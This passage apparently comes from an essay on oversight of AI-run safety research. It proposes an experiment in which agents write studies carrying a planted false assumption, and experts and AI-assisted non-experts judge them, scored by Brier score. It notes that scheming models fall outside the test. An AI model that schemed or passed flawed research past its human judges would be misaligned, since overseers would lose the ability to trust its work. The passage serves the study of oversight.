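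An experiment on the final assessment could combine these ideas. Researchers would choose 200 settled questions and have agents write ten studies on each. For half of the questions, they would plant a false assumption that leads all ten studies to the same wrong answer. Experts, and non-experts with AI help, would then estimate the probability that each set of studies had reached the right answer. Someone who treated the studies as independent might say 99% every time, for a Brier score of about 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

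If the non-experts scored about as well as the experts, Carlsmith's hope would look much more realistic. If they were confident about the flawed sets even with the best help available, Bowkis and colleagues would be right that checking individual studies is not enough. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with stronger agents and the same judges. If the scores fell steadily, as success rates did in the four oversight games, developers could estimate how capable a model can become before people can no longer judge its safety research.

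The experiment would still not cover scheming, and it could include only questions that someone has already answered. To go beyond those limits, developers would need evidence about the model's aims as well as its work.
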